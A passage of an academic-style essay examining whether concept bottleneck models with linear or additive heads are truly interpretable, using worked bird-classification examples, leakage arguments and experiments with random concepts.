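An opaque network that scores 200 bird species can itself serve as the backbone, with its score for each species as one feature. A linear head can then give each species a weight of 1 on its own feature and 0 on every other, with no offsets. This table of weights is the identity matrix, which leaves the network's scores unchanged.

Suppose the opaque network gives a photograph 9.1 for northern cardinal and 5.3 for scarlet tanager (both numbers are invented). The new head calculates

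cardinal score = 1 × 9.1 + 0 × 5.3 + 0 × … = 9.1

and the model predicts a cardinal, as before. The table compares this head with others for the same 200 species, using the 20 features per class that Wong and colleagues needed on ImageNet.

| Head | Features per species | Non-zero weights in total |
|---|---|---|
| Dense layer on ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 409,600 |
| Sparse layer | about 20 | about 4,000 |
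| QPM | at most 5 | at most 1,000 |
| Identity | 1 | 200 |

No head can use fewer than one feature per species if every species' score is to depend on the photograph. The identity head also loses no accuracy. Built on the standard network that Koh and colleagues trained, it would misclassify 17.5 per cent of the birds, fewer than any of their bottlenecks. It is causally faithful too, because lowering the cardinal feature to 4.0 lowers the cardinal's score to 4.0 and makes the tanager win, exactly as the weights predict. But it explains the cardinal's score of 9.1 only by pointing to a feature that is that same score. The calculation is the same as in the standard network. The builder has only drawn the line between backbone and head one layer later, so that the 409,600 weights of the old last layer now count as part of the backbone.

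The same trick works with the input-dependent coefficients θ of a self-explaining network, even when the features they multiply are raw pixels. For any opaque score F(x), one can set each coefficient to

θᵢ(x) = F(x) × xᵢ / (x₁² + x₂² + …)

and the sum of θᵢ(x) × xᵢ is then exactly F(x), unless every pixel is zero. With two pixels of 3 and 4 and an opaque score of 50, the coefficients are 6 and 8, and 6 × 3 + 8 × 4 = 50. Here the inputs have clear meanings and the opacity sits in the weights. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that a model with such unconstrained coefficients is "surely no more interpretable than" any deep network. They therefore require the coefficients to vary slowly as the concepts change.

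Training can produce something similar to an identity head, even though nobody would build one on purpose. In some systems, a selector network marks the few parts of an input that supposedly matter, and a predictor labels the input from those parts alone. The choice of parts can then encode the label. A selector might keep a patch of background in one corner for "healthy" and in another for "ill", and the predictor would only need to learn which corner goes with which label. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, show that popular methods allow this when developers train the two networks together. Their remedy uses a predictor that has learned to estimate the label from any subset of the input, so the selector gets no benefit from encoding the label in its choice of parts.

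*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) attributes joint training to a shortage of annotations that record which features really matter. Without such annotations, developers optimise accuracy and sparsity together, the two measures on which the identity head does best.

### Requirements that would exclude it

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola define a self-explaining model as one whose terms combine without interacting, whose output never falls when a term rises, whose coefficients are stable, whose concepts are few, and whose concepts are each "an interpretable representation" of the input. On a task with ten classes, an identity head satisfies every condition except the last, so the problem lies in whether the concepts are interpretable. The definition leaves open what counts as interpretable because that depends on the application.

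An identity head could meet the requirement that each feature have a fixed meaning people can recognise. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give their learned concepts a meaning by showing the training examples that activate each one most. For an identity head's cardinal feature, nearly all of those examples would be cardinals, and a reader would correctly name the feature "cardinal". Wong and colleagues' workers could probably have guessed such a model's choices very well, which suggests that people can predict a model's output without understanding how the model produced it.

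*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) deletes candidate concepts that are too similar to class names, to avoid explaining that an image is a cat because it is a cat. This removes circular explanations from the list of names but does not control the values computed for the remaining concepts.

Training each score against concept labels is a stricter requirement. A unit that has to be high for every crested bird cannot simply be the cardinal score. It can still contain that score, though, as a small example shows. Number the species from 1 to 200 and write s for the number. Let the crest unit output 0.80 + 0.0005s for a crested species and 0.10 + 0.0005s for any other. Anyone who counts values above 0.5 as "crested" will find the unit correct whenever the backbone has identified the species. Each species now has its own value, vₛ, and a linear head can give species s a weight of 2vₛ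 and an offset of −vₛ². Its score for a crest value of p is

2vₛp − vₛ² = p² − (p − vₛ)²

which is highest for the species whose value is closest to p. The head can therefore recover the opaque network's entire answer from one correctly labelled concept. Trained models also exploit this kind of gap. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports high accuracy from concepts that carry no information about the label, and leakage even when the concepts are empty.

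Limiting the information in each concept score closes that gap. The true value of a yes-or-no concept holds at most one bit, while picking out one of 200 equally common species takes about 7.6 bits, so a score limited to its concept's information isn't enough to identify the species. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) presents Minimal CBMs, a version of these models in which an extra component predicts each learned representation from its concept. If the prediction is accurate, the representation contains little beyond that concept. All crested birds would then have nearly the same crest score, and the 0.0005s would disappear.

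Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same 112 attributes, so a network could also identify the species by some unexplained route and then look up its list. Every score would match its concept and contain no other information. Only about a tenth of the attributes are present in a typical species, so two species with none in common would differ on about a fifth of the list. If the network misidentified the species 17.5 per cent of the time, about 0.175 × 0.2 = 3.5 per cent of the concept scores would be wrong, and fewer if the confused species looked alike. Koh and colleagues measured concept error rates of 3 to 3.4 per cent in their models. Those rates cannot rule out a lookup, though they don't show that the models use one. To rule it out, one would have to change the crest in a photograph and see whether the crest score changes with it.

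All of these requirements apply to the scores that the head receives, and we can't tell from the head's weights whether a model meets them. Claiming that the model is transparent therefore requires evidence about the backbone and the layer that produces the scores. This is the relocation argument's strongest result, and it holds even if an explanation doesn't have to cover the whole path.

### Strong and weak versions

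The strong version of the view is that a readable head adds no transparency. Sokol and Vogt's remark about linear models on learned features comes close to it. Baniecki and Biecek apply it to prototype networks, which they call "at most explainable, but uninterpretable", partly because they could replace a network's bird prototypes with pieces of cars and lose little accuracy. They argue that such a network is no more guaranteed to be correct than a black box, and that its apparent openness may give users a false sense of security. If so, a readable head could leave users worse off than having no explanation.

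More authors hold the weak version, that the gain in transparency is smaller than the builders claim. Lipton asks that any claim about interpretability specify which kind it means. Madsen and colleagues say that models of this sort are often "not completely interpretable" because their designers constrained only one part of the model. An earlier survey, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), calls the term "white-box" slightly misleading for the same reason. It quotes Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg's warning that inherent interpretability is "merely a claim" until somebody verifies it.

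Critics of prototype networks often cite *This Looks Like That... Does it?* by Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021). They used faint noise and image compression to make ProtoPNet's explanations misleading, and conclude that image patches with similar learned features need not look similar to a person. But they also write that prototype methods "undoubtedly yield interpretable decisions in many cases", and describe their paper as a call for caution.

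Philosophers have mostly supplied concepts for this argument rather than making it themselves. Duede notes that deep networks are fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since anyone can inspect every weight, but that one cannot generally translate the calculation into statements about the thing it models. He adds that ordinary regression is intelligible because its variables stand for things somebody observed. He also draws on Kathleen Creel, who asks whether one can know which high-level rules turn a model's inputs into outputs, and how its parts carry out those rules. A linear head lets a reader answer both questions for the last step, but neither for the backbone. Duede does not discuss models that combine a deep backbone with a linear head.

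The strong version of this argument is true of the identity head, but it doesn't fit all the evidence on real prediction heads. Wong and colleagues' sparse head helped to expose a real fault in a language model. Correcting concepts improved the knee x-ray grades, and a radiologist can check a bone spur without knowing the grade. With an identity head, the radiologist could correct only the answer. Even Baniecki and Biecek limit their harshest judgement to prototype networks. They recommend considering concept bottlenecks where security matters, partly because any shortcut a model takes through labelled concepts would at least be named.

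## The case for transparency of a stated scope

On the middle view, whether a model is transparent depends on what one wants explained. A concept bottleneck with a linear head is transparent about which concept scores led to the prediction "cardinal", but not about how the backbone computed them. People who hold this view deny that explaining a decision always requires explaining the whole path from the input.

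The view would have almost no content if builders could state the scope as loosely as they liked, so it matters how precisely they state it.

### Five conditions

The most explicit attempt comes from Guide Labs, which trains language models with a layer of named concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) calls a model inherently interpretable only relative to a type of explanation, a set of permitted changes, a description of each variable, a tolerance for error and a minimum share of the prediction that the explanation must cover. Once these are fixed, the training procedure has to produce models that meet five conditions. The table applies these conditions to the invented cardinal example.

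| Condition | What it requires | Met | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation help to compute the output | The crest score is a term in the cardinal's sum | A probe detects "crest" in a network that may never use it |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts what a change will do | Setting the crest score to 0 should cost the cardinal 3.0 × 0.80 = 2.40 points, and does | A slope measured at one point gives the wrong size for a large change |
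| Validity | Training has prepared the model for that change | Uncrested birds in training often scored near 0 | Someone sets the crest score to 40 |
| Interpretation | The description correctly says what the variable encodes | The score follows the crest, whatever the background | The score also rises when a garden feeder is in view |
| Coverage | The described variables account for a set share of the prediction, and the builders report the rest | The model has no bypass | A bypass supplies most of the cardinal's score |

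An explanation agrees with the model if |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ, where Δ is the change in the output score when someone alters the variable and reruns the model, Δ̂ is the change the explanation predicted beforehand, and ξ is the tolerance. A weighted sum satisfies this condition with ξ = 0. If the crest instead contributed 3p² points, its slope at p = 0.80 would be 4.8. An explanation based on that slope would predict a loss of 3.84 points from setting p to 0, but the actual loss would be 1.92.

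The head returns an answer for any number, so validity is easy to overlook. In Koh and colleagues' joint bird models, the head receives raw scores. A raw score of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half, so a user who entered 0 to mean "no crest" would be entering "undecided". The same problem arises with the model's inputs. Replacing a word with a blank can measure how much the word mattered, but the result means little if the model was never trained on blanks. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained their own model, Steerling-8B, on text with words masked out.

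To measure coverage, they write the output score as the sum of the concepts' contributions plus a remainder that no concept explains. If the concepts contribute 4.85 to the cardinal's score of 6 and a bypass contributes the remaining 1.15, the concepts account for about 81 per cent of the score. That would meet a threshold of 80 per cent but not one of 90.

Madsen and colleagues state that inherent interpretability "does not mean total mechanistic transparency". They promise answers to specified questions and make no claim about every neuron. By their account, a concept bottleneck is inherently interpretable with respect to its concepts. A concept bottleneck that classifies birds could still fail to be interpretable with respect to which part of a photograph mattered, because a network trained only on whole photographs has not learned to handle missing patches.

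Guide Labs wrote the definition alongside the model it describes, so the architecture unsurprisingly satisfies much of it. But the definition also shows how such a model could fail.

### The "sports" variable

Nativeness, agreement and validity make up causal faithfulness, while interpretation and coverage make up semantic faithfulness. To show that an explanation can be causally faithful without being semantically faithful, Madsen and colleagues imagine a variable labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. If raising the variable made the next word more likely to be "he", the explanation would predict the size of that shift correctly, but a reader would wrongly attribute all of it to sport.

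Checking the arithmetic and checking the labels require different evidence. If a variable labelled "sport" also encodes gender, changing it and rerunning the model will confirm the arithmetic every time without revealing that the label is incomplete. To find the gender information, somebody has to compare texts that differ in gender but not in sport. This problem is called leakage, and Madsen and colleagues class it as a failure of semantic faithfulness for this reason.

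A builder can secure nativeness and agreement by choosing the right architecture, but interpretation depends on the annotations and on how well the model learned them. Much of the disagreement between the first two views seems to arise because defenders focus on the properties the architecture guarantees, while critics focus on interpretation, which it does not guarantee.

### Creel's three levels

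Philosophers had already divided transparency along other lines. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, starts from the fact that scientists depend on software whose opacity they often cannot remove. Rather than give up on transparency, Creel separates three things that a person might know about a program:

- Algorithmic transparency is knowledge of the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs.
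- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, including the hardware and the data.

Any of these can exist without the others. Removing opacity altogether would take all three, but Creel argues that one can be enough for a particular goal.

On Koh and colleagues' bird task, a linear head does well at every level of transparency, since one can also see from a log of the 112 concept scores what the head did with a given photograph. The backbone does much worse. Someone with the weights could trace every unit's response to a photograph, but Creel points out that for a deep network such a trace would still not show why the network classified the image correctly, or how much each unit contributed.

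Run transparency also includes knowing how people produced the data, which can't be learned from the head or the backbone. Creel's example is the use of prior arrests to predict whether a defendant will offend again. Where the chance of arrest for the same crime depends on race, the arrest count introduces a racial bias. To find that bias, one has to know how people collected the data, because studying the algorithm or the code won't reveal it. For the birds, one has to know that Koh and colleagues took a vote within each species.

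Creel also warns that following one path through a program is a weaker achievement than understanding the program, and that neither can substitute for the other. The term-by-term table for the cardinal shows one such path, for a single prediction. The head's full table of weights applies to every photograph, but it covers only the computation from the concept scores onwards.

### Reaching the same answer as the user

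Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, define interpretability through the person who uses the model. Let m be the model, h the user's own way of drawing conclusions, and τ a translation from the model's variables into the user's words. The model is interpretable to that user if

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

for every input x. In other words, translating the model's answer gives the same result as translating the input and letting the user answer. If the scores translate to "red breast, crest, cone-shaped bill, no black on the wing", a birder says "cardinal", and so should the model. Where the two agree on only some inputs, the model is partially interpretable. Someone who knows nothing about birds would need to learn the rule first.

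Nobody could check this directly on photographs, since even 100 black-or-white pixels can form 2¹⁰⁰ images, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Barbiero and colleagues therefore check the step from concepts to label instead. This is legitimate if the label is "conditionally interpretable", meaning that once one knows the concepts, the pixels add no information about the label. A bottleneck without a bypass satisfies this condition by design. For the four-concept cardinal head, that leaves only 16 combinations of present and absent concepts to check.

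With 112 concepts, however, there are 2¹¹² combinations (about 5 × 10³³), more than for the 100 pixels. Barbiero and colleagues recommend building the label from small steps with few inputs each. If each species' score depended on five yes-or-no concepts, there would be 32 cases per species.

The translation must also be sound, meaning that a word and its translation apply to the same objects. Correct answers don't guarantee this. In one of their examples, a model with Latin names outputs "unum" (one) for a picture of a zero. Even with the names for zero and one swapped, the model can still classify numbers as odd or even without a mistake, so someone has to compare the names with the pictures to find the swap.

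Under this definition, the bird model's head is interpretable to a birder who accepts its weights, and the backbone is irrelevant, provided that the translation is sound. Most of the critics' objections concern whether it is. The crest score from the previous section, which contained a hidden encoding of the species, also makes the label conditionally interpretable, because a reader who knows the exact score can work out the label from it alone.

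The identity head seems to meet both this definition and the five conditions. It is causally faithful, and nothing bypasses its features. A description such as "how strongly the network favours cardinal" would be accurate, and any user who learned that the cardinal had the highest score would conclude "cardinal". Stating the scope at least makes it clear that this transparency is empty, because the head shows only which species scored highest. One can exclude the head only by adding a purpose, as Creel does when she ties transparency to a goal.

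### Where an explanation may stop

The middle view still needs a reason why an explanation may end at the concept scores. One argument is that accepted explanations also end somewhere. Nobody expects the rule list for Broward County to explain how a clerk established the defendant's age, and the ornithologist's explanation of why a bird is a sparrow ends when she points to its throat. If those explanations are good enough, it seems unfair to reject a model because its explanation ends at "crested head, 0.80".

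The comparison with tables assumes too much about the inputs. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Standard Interpretable Model* that linear models, decision trees and neural additive models assume their inputs already mean something to people, which is not true by default of images and text. They compare more than 50 methods and find none that builds this meaning into the architecture. Existing methods assume it, train for it, or at best repair it afterwards.

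Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, makes a similar distinction. A deep network's inputs and outputs often stand for particular aspects of the world, as the variables in a regression do, but he finds no evidence to justify a general belief that the units in between do too. A concept score is one of those units, but its builders trained it to match a label, so there is more reason to think it stands for something in the world than there is for most of the others.

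Measured inputs can mislead too. A court's count of prior arrests can be accurate and still misrepresent how often someone has offended. But investigators can discover this without consulting the model, by looking at how police make and record arrests. A measured input is a reasonable place for an explanation to stop because people can check it independently, so a learned score should also be acceptable where they can check it that way.

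### When someone can check a learned score

The features in the score need names that refer to things people can observe for themselves. A radiologist can look for a bone spur on an x-ray, but can't check the x-ray for feature 1,204 until somebody says what it represents. Names chosen afterwards need care because, as Madsen and colleagues warn, a person may rate a proposed label as reasonable without asking whether they would have arrived at it themselves. Madsen and colleagues therefore compare the proposed label with labels that people produce independently.

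The check also has to be about the case at hand. Koh and colleagues' concept error rates measure agreement with labels assigned to each species, so they don't measure whether a score matches its own photograph.

Checking only whether a score falls on the right side of 0.5 is not enough, because the head uses its exact value. Barbiero and colleagues propose that a score should at least rank objects as people do. They tested this with the concept "red" by asking models that handle both images and text which of two pictures was redder, and some gave inconsistent rankings. Moondream2 was one of the worst, but its learned features contained the necessary information. The researchers made a series of reference images of increasing redness and matched each test image to the nearest one in those features, which recovered the order perfectly.

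Redness suits such a test because the experimenters could generate it in known amounts, which would be much harder with bone spurs. A correct ranking is also weaker evidence than it may appear. In the example of the crest score with a hidden species code, crested birds score between 0.8005 and 0.90 and all others between 0.1005 and 0.20, so every crested bird ranks above every uncrested one, as people would rank them. The small differences among birds that people would rank equal encode the species, and the proposed test does not restrict those differences.

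Finally, a check made under one set of conditions may not carry over to another. People know how a bathroom scale works, so they can predict that it will misread on a thick carpet. They can judge a learned concept score only by its past accuracy. When Koh and colleagues swapped the backgrounds behind the birds in their photographs, concept errors rose, and a user could not have predicted this from the head's weights. People also have only past accuracy to go on when they judge an ornithologist's identifications, which other birders can test. This suggests trusting a concept score about as far as one would trust an expert with the same record on the same kind of photograph.

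The stopping-point argument therefore works for only some scores. If a radiologist confirms a bone spur on the x-ray, how the backbone detected it no longer matters for that finding. Similarly, the network's opacity did not undermine the work of Duede's mathematicians once they had justified their conjecture by other means. For the bird models, the published figures support a narrower claim, that the species scores follow exactly from the concept scores and that the concept scores usually match the species' labels, though less often on unfamiliar backgrounds. These figures do not test whether a crest score reflects the crest in a particular photograph.

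## Whether a linear or additive head constrains the features beneath it

A radiologist can check a bone spur but not feature 1,204, so it matters whether a readable head pushes the backbone towards features that people can check. A dense linear head barely constrains the features, even though a weighted sum of them has to produce the answer. A calculation with just two features shows this.

### Turning the features

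Suppose a backbone gives each photograph two features: *a*, for how red the bird is, and *b*, for how black its wings are. Zero stands for an average bird, so either can be negative. The head gives the cardinal weights of 3 and −4 and the tanager weights of 4 and 3 (the numbers are again invented). Now add a layer to the end of the backbone that replaces *a* and *b* with two mixtures,

u = 0.6a − 0.8b

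v = 0.8a + 0.6b

and change each species' weights by the same formula. Geometrically, this turns the photographs and the weights around zero by about 53 degrees. The table follows a photograph with a = 3 and b = −1.

| | Before the turn | After the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the photograph | 3 and −1 | 2.6 and 1.8 |
| Cardinal weights | 3 and −4 | 5 and 0 |
| Cardinal score | 9 + 4 = 13 | 13 + 0 = 13 |
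| Tanager weights | 4 and 3 | 0 and 5 |
| Tanager score | 12 − 3 = 9 | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| Sum of squared weights | 50 | 50 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 14 | 10 |

The scores of every other photograph stay the same too. If R is the rotation, z the features and w the weights, the new score is (Rw)·(Rz) = w·z, because rotating two vectors together changes neither their lengths nor the angle between them. We therefore can't tell from the predictions whether the head is adding up redness and wing colour or two unnamed mixtures. The same is true for a rotation by any angle, and for any other reversible mixing of the features if the weights are adjusted to compensate. For the 2,048 features of ResNet-50, such a mixing has about 4.2 million adjustable numbers.

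Real backbones may still favour some axes over others. ResNet-50, for example, sets negative activations to zero, then averages each channel to produce its final features, and setting them to zero treats single features differently from mixtures. This difference comes from the backbone, since the linear head would work equally well with any of the mixtures.

### What a sparsity penalty adds

The last two rows of the table show what changes when training penalises the weights. A penalty on squared weights is the same before and after the turn, so it can't distinguish the two versions. A penalty on absolute weights falls from 14 to 10. If the backbone is still learning while this penalty applies, training has a reason to settle on particular axes, namely those that keep the absolute weights small. (With a frozen backbone, as in Wong and colleagues' experiments, the penalty can only choose among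 the features that are already there.)

In this example, the penalty favours the version without names. Redness counts towards both species, so it needs two weights. The feature *u* needs only one, because it is the cardinal's score divided by five. The sparsest solution is again the identity head. Sparsity favours features that align with the labels, and it is a matter of luck whether they also align with anything a person would call a part or a colour.

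Builders can prevent the extreme case, where each feature detects a single class, by making classes share features, as QPM does. But a shared feature may still group classes arbitrarily. For example, it could be high for the cardinal, the tanager and thirty other bird species that have no visible trait in common.

The penalty also depends on units. Multiplying a feature by ten and dividing its weight by ten leaves the predictions unchanged but cuts the penalty on that weight to a tenth. Builders therefore usually rescale the features first. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, for example, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) give every concept score a mean of zero and a variance of one before they fit a sparse head. This puts the features on a common scale for the penalty, but the choice of unit is a convention and doesn't indicate what a feature represents.

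### Curves over learned features

An additive head with curved terms constrains the features somewhat more than a linear head does. Squaring *u* gives 0.36a² − 0.96ab + 0.64b², and the middle term depends on *a* and *b* together. A sum of separate curves in *u* and *v* is therefore usually not a sum of separate curves in *a* and *b*, so one can't rotate the features freely.

One can still stretch each feature separately. Suppose a term in the score is 2z. If the backbone outputs t = z³ instead of z, the head can use twice the cube root of t and make the same predictions. But the plot of that term changes from a straight line to a curve that is very steep near zero and nearly flat further out.

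In a table of patients, the units come from outside the model. If a plot of risk against age rises steeply after 70, a doctor knows who the over-70s are and can compare the rise with other evidence. A reader learns nothing from an equally exact plot for feature 1,204 that rises steeply after 1.7, because they don't know which photographs lie beyond 1.7 or whether the steepness reflects anything except the scale the backbone learned.

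Additive models can be hard to read even on ordinary tabular data, because different sets of curves can give the same predictions. *Challenges in Interpretability of Additive Models* (2025) describes several kinds of this problem, called nonidentifiability, and argues for restraint in calling such models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical use. In the simplest kind, raising one curve by 1 and lowering another by 1 leaves every prediction unchanged. Builders can prevent this kind by centring every curve on zero.

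Correlated columns cause more trouble. Suppose all the patients in a table left school at 18, so that the years since school always equal age minus 18. A model that adds 0.05 × age to the risk score then predicts the same as one that adds

0.15 × age − 0.10 × years since school − 1.8

The second model's plot for age is three times as steep, and its other plot makes time since school look protective. Someone who knows what the columns mean can spot the problem, but there is no such knowledge for two correlated learned features.

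Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless suggest applying their additive models to learned representations. The *Neural Additive Image Model* (2024) does something similar, combining additive terms for ordinary table columns with a diffusion autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a vector and can generate an image from a vector. Moving gradually from one vector to another and generating the images in between shows what changes as the prediction rises. A case study examines how hosts' pictures relate to the prices of Airbnb rentals. The generated pictures serve as a kind of label for the direction between the two vectors. But several things may change at once, such as the lighting and the host's expression, and a person still has to judge which of them mattered.

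Fitting the additive model to predicted concepts gives each axis a name from the start. The crest plot runs from 0 to 1, although a score of 0.8 is on the network's own scale and does not measure a crest. Such a plot could expose some kinds of leakage. In the earlier example, where the crest score also encoded the species, a flexible head could give each species a curve that peaks at that species' score. A reader would see a narrow spike at, say, 0.83, which no ordinary idea of a crest explains. A smooth curve would not prove that the score is free of leakage, since a linear head could decode the same score with straight lines.

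### Meaningless concepts

If the head hardly constrains the features, it should also work with features chosen at random. In the two-feature example, suppose somebody replaces redness and wing colour with two arbitrary mixtures and names them after words that have nothing to do with birds:

"record" = a + 2b

"handle" = 3a + b

The photograph with *a* = 3 and *b* = −1 scores 1 on "record" and 8 on "handle". A head with weights of −3 and 2 gives the cardinal −3 + 16 = 13 points, and one with weights of 1 and 1 gives the tanager 1 + 8 = 9, as before. We can recover *a* and *b* from the two scores because two equations are enough to find two unknowns. This fails only when one mixture is a multiple of the other.

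The same algebra holds for any number of features. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, considered a concept layer whose weights are random numbers, and asked how well a linear head on k such concepts can imitate a linear head on all d features of the backbone. They proved that the average squared error of the best imitation, E, satisfies

E(k) ≤ λ (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² when k is less than d

E(k) = 0 when k is at least d

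where λ is the variance of the features in the direction in which they vary most, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights in the head being imitated. With half as many random concepts as features, the limit on the error is half of what it would be with none. Once there are as many concepts as features, the imitation is perfect.

Fewer may be enough in practice. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that a backbone's features usually vary together. Suppose they lie in a flat space with only m independent directions, which the columns of a matrix U describe. If P holds the random weights and c the resulting concept scores, one can recover the features as

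z = U (PU)⁺ c

where the raised plus sign marks the pseudoinverse, the standard way of solving such a set of equations. This needs only m random concepts. If 512 features were all combinations of the same 40 numbers, 40 random concepts would do. Schmalwasser and colleagues extend the argument to features that lie on a curved surface, but there the head may have to be non-linear to undo the mixing.

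Schmalwasser and colleagues also tested random concepts on real networks. They studied post-hoc concept bottlenecks, in which builders keep a finished backbone unchanged and train only a concept layer and a head on top. The concept labels come from a separate annotated dataset or from a model that handles both images and text. For the test, they replaced the learned concept layer with random weights, froze it, and trained only a linear head with a sparsity penalty. They did this for CUB, for the artificial images described below, and for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs of 10 and 100 kinds of object.

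As the number of random concepts grew, accuracy approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck. Models with learned concepts, named from an annotated image collection, a knowledge graph or a language model, did only marginally better than models with the same number of random concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues also trained a linear decoder to reconstruct the backbone's features from the random scores. Its error fell steadily as they added concepts, which fits the explanation that the head uses a scrambled form of the original features.

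Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, used random phrases instead of random weights. Their backbone was CLIP, which turns images and texts into comparable vectors of the same length (here 512). The score for a phrase is the similarity between its vector and the image's. They argue informally, without proof, that if a linear head can separate the classes using the full vectors, it can very probably also separate them using random concepts, once the number of concepts is proportional to the length of the vectors.

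Srivastava and colleagues tested this with phrases made of one to five words drawn at random from an English word list. On CIFAR-10, eight such phrases gave an accuracy of 63.5 per cent, 32 gave 84.0, 64 gave 89.8 and 512 gave 92.6. A linear classifier on CLIP's own features reached 94.6. With 64 phrases, an eighth of the number of features, the model was therefore within five points of that classifier. The paper's limit on the error has dropped by only an eighth at that number, so it is a very conservative guide to accuracy. The model can pick the right label out of ten as long as that label scores highest, even if the scores are not exact.

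The next table compares the random phrases with LaBo, a method that selects concepts written by a language model. UCF-101 consists of stills from videos of human actions, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. Neither model has a sparsity penalty. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Task | Number of concepts | Random phrases | LaBo | No bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.20 | 90.93 | 94.59 |
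| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.50 | 70.98 | 77.53 |
| UCF-101 | 202 | 79.15 | 84.62 | 95.00 |
| CUB | 400 | 52.23 | 65.13 | 71.68 |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 68.78 | 69.86 | 75.25 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 72.82 | 72.86 | 73.03 |

The ImageNet row fits the algebra, since the 1,000 concepts outnumber the 512 features and all three models are practically equal. On the birds, the chosen concepts have a 13-point advantage. Schmalwasser and colleagues found only a marginal one on the same birds with a different backbone, ResNet-18, so the size of the gap seems to depend on the network as well as the number of concepts. Random phrases also carry some meaning. One of Wang and Paschke's examples, "river bright stone", could well score higher for outdoor scenes than for indoor ones.

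Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the effect to using two linear layers in a row. If the concept layer multiplies the features z by a matrix A and the head multiplies the result by a matrix B, the output is BAz, the same as multiplying z once by the matrix BA. They built such models with random strings of letters and with terms from Roman law as the concepts. Accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet stayed above 85 per cent, compared with 91.3 per cent for a linear classifier on the backbone's features.

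They conclude that these models' behaviour does not depend on the concept set. That claim is too strong for small sets, because k concepts can pass on at most k independent numbers, and the choice of concepts determines which ones. Their set of random strings had 2,500 members, more than the backbone's 2,048 features.

To keep the two layers from merging into one, Tapli and colleagues give the concept layer a hidden stage that sets negative values to zero. They also train the head to imitate a linear classifier on the raw features. The resulting model reached 85.5 per cent accuracy with relevant concepts and roughly 60 per cent with random ones, on a task where guessing would give 1 per cent. Meaningless concepts therefore still pass on a great deal of information about the label, and Tapli and colleagues say that these models still need to be checked for leakage.

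High accuracy on the labels is no evidence that the concepts match their names, at least when there are many concepts, because a random layer would support the same accuracy. But none of these experiments shows that the named concepts are wrong, and a concept layer may still measure crests accurately.

### Few concepts per decision

The obvious reply is that nobody should use hundreds of concepts for one decision. Srivastava and colleagues propose to measure this by the number of effective concepts, which is the average number of non-zero weights per class in the head:

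NEC = (number of non-zero weights) ÷ (number of classes)

A head for 200 species with 1,000 non-zero weights has an NEC of 5. The model may contain many more than five concepts in total, as long as each class uses only a few.

The VLG-CBM paper recommends comparing models at a number of effective concepts (NEC) of 5, which is few enough for a person to inspect easily. VLG-CBM takes its concepts from a language model and its labels from an object detector that looks for each concept in the photograph. The table compares its accuracy, in per cent, with that of the older label-free concept bottleneck at five concepts per class.

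| Task and backbone | Random concepts | Label-free | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.55 | 84.05 | 88.55 |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.52 | 56.52 | 65.73 |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.04 | 52.88 | 59.74 |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.37 | 31.35 | 60.38 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.49 | 60.30 | 73.15 |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.91 | 53.51 | 75.79 |

At this limit, random concepts trail VLG-CBM by 7 to 42 points. When Srivastava and colleagues averaged over six limits from 5 to 30, the gap narrowed to between 2 and 26 points. There is no single limit at which random concepts catch up, but on CIFAR-10 they came close to the best accuracy once the limit was high enough.

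The last row is an exception. With a ResNet-18 backbone, five random concepts per species beat the label-free model by 15 points, possibly because the ResNet-18 in such studies has often already learned to classify these birds (Tapli and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned theirs on CUB). If the features already group the photographs by species, almost any small set of directions in feature space will separate many of the groups.

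Limiting the number of effective concepts reduces accuracy by varying amounts. On CIFAR-10, Wang and Paschke cut an ordinary post-hoc bottleneck from 57 effective concepts to 5, and accuracy fell from 91.4 to 85.9 per cent. At 3, it was 84.4 per cent. VLG-CBM lost much less accuracy on ImageNet with ResNet-50, where its 73.15 per cent at five concepts was less than a point below its average over all six limits.

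Showing a user only the five largest terms of a longer sum is no substitute for training the model with a limit on the number of terms. Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per class in several bird classifiers. This changed the decision for 49 per cent of photographs in the label-free model, 81 per cent in LaBo and 98 per cent in LM4CV, but only 0.12 per cent in VLG-CBM, which they had trained with the limit.

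Wang and Paschke reduce the number of concepts in another way, by arranging the classes in a tree and giving each branching point its own concepts. The tree first sorts a photograph into "animal" or "vehicle" and then into narrower groups. With four branching points and 60 concepts, it reached 91.6 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 while using about seven concepts per class. With random phrases as concepts, accuracy was only 76.5 per cent. Cutting the tree to three effective concepts still gave 90.6 per cent.

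The tree makes random concepts less useful because each branching point needs its own full set, but it does not exclude them. With 512 random phrases in total, accuracy returned to 90.4. The tree can also reach a correct answer using the wrong concepts. It correctly recognised a photograph of bowling partly from "colored cue ball markings", which belong to billiards.

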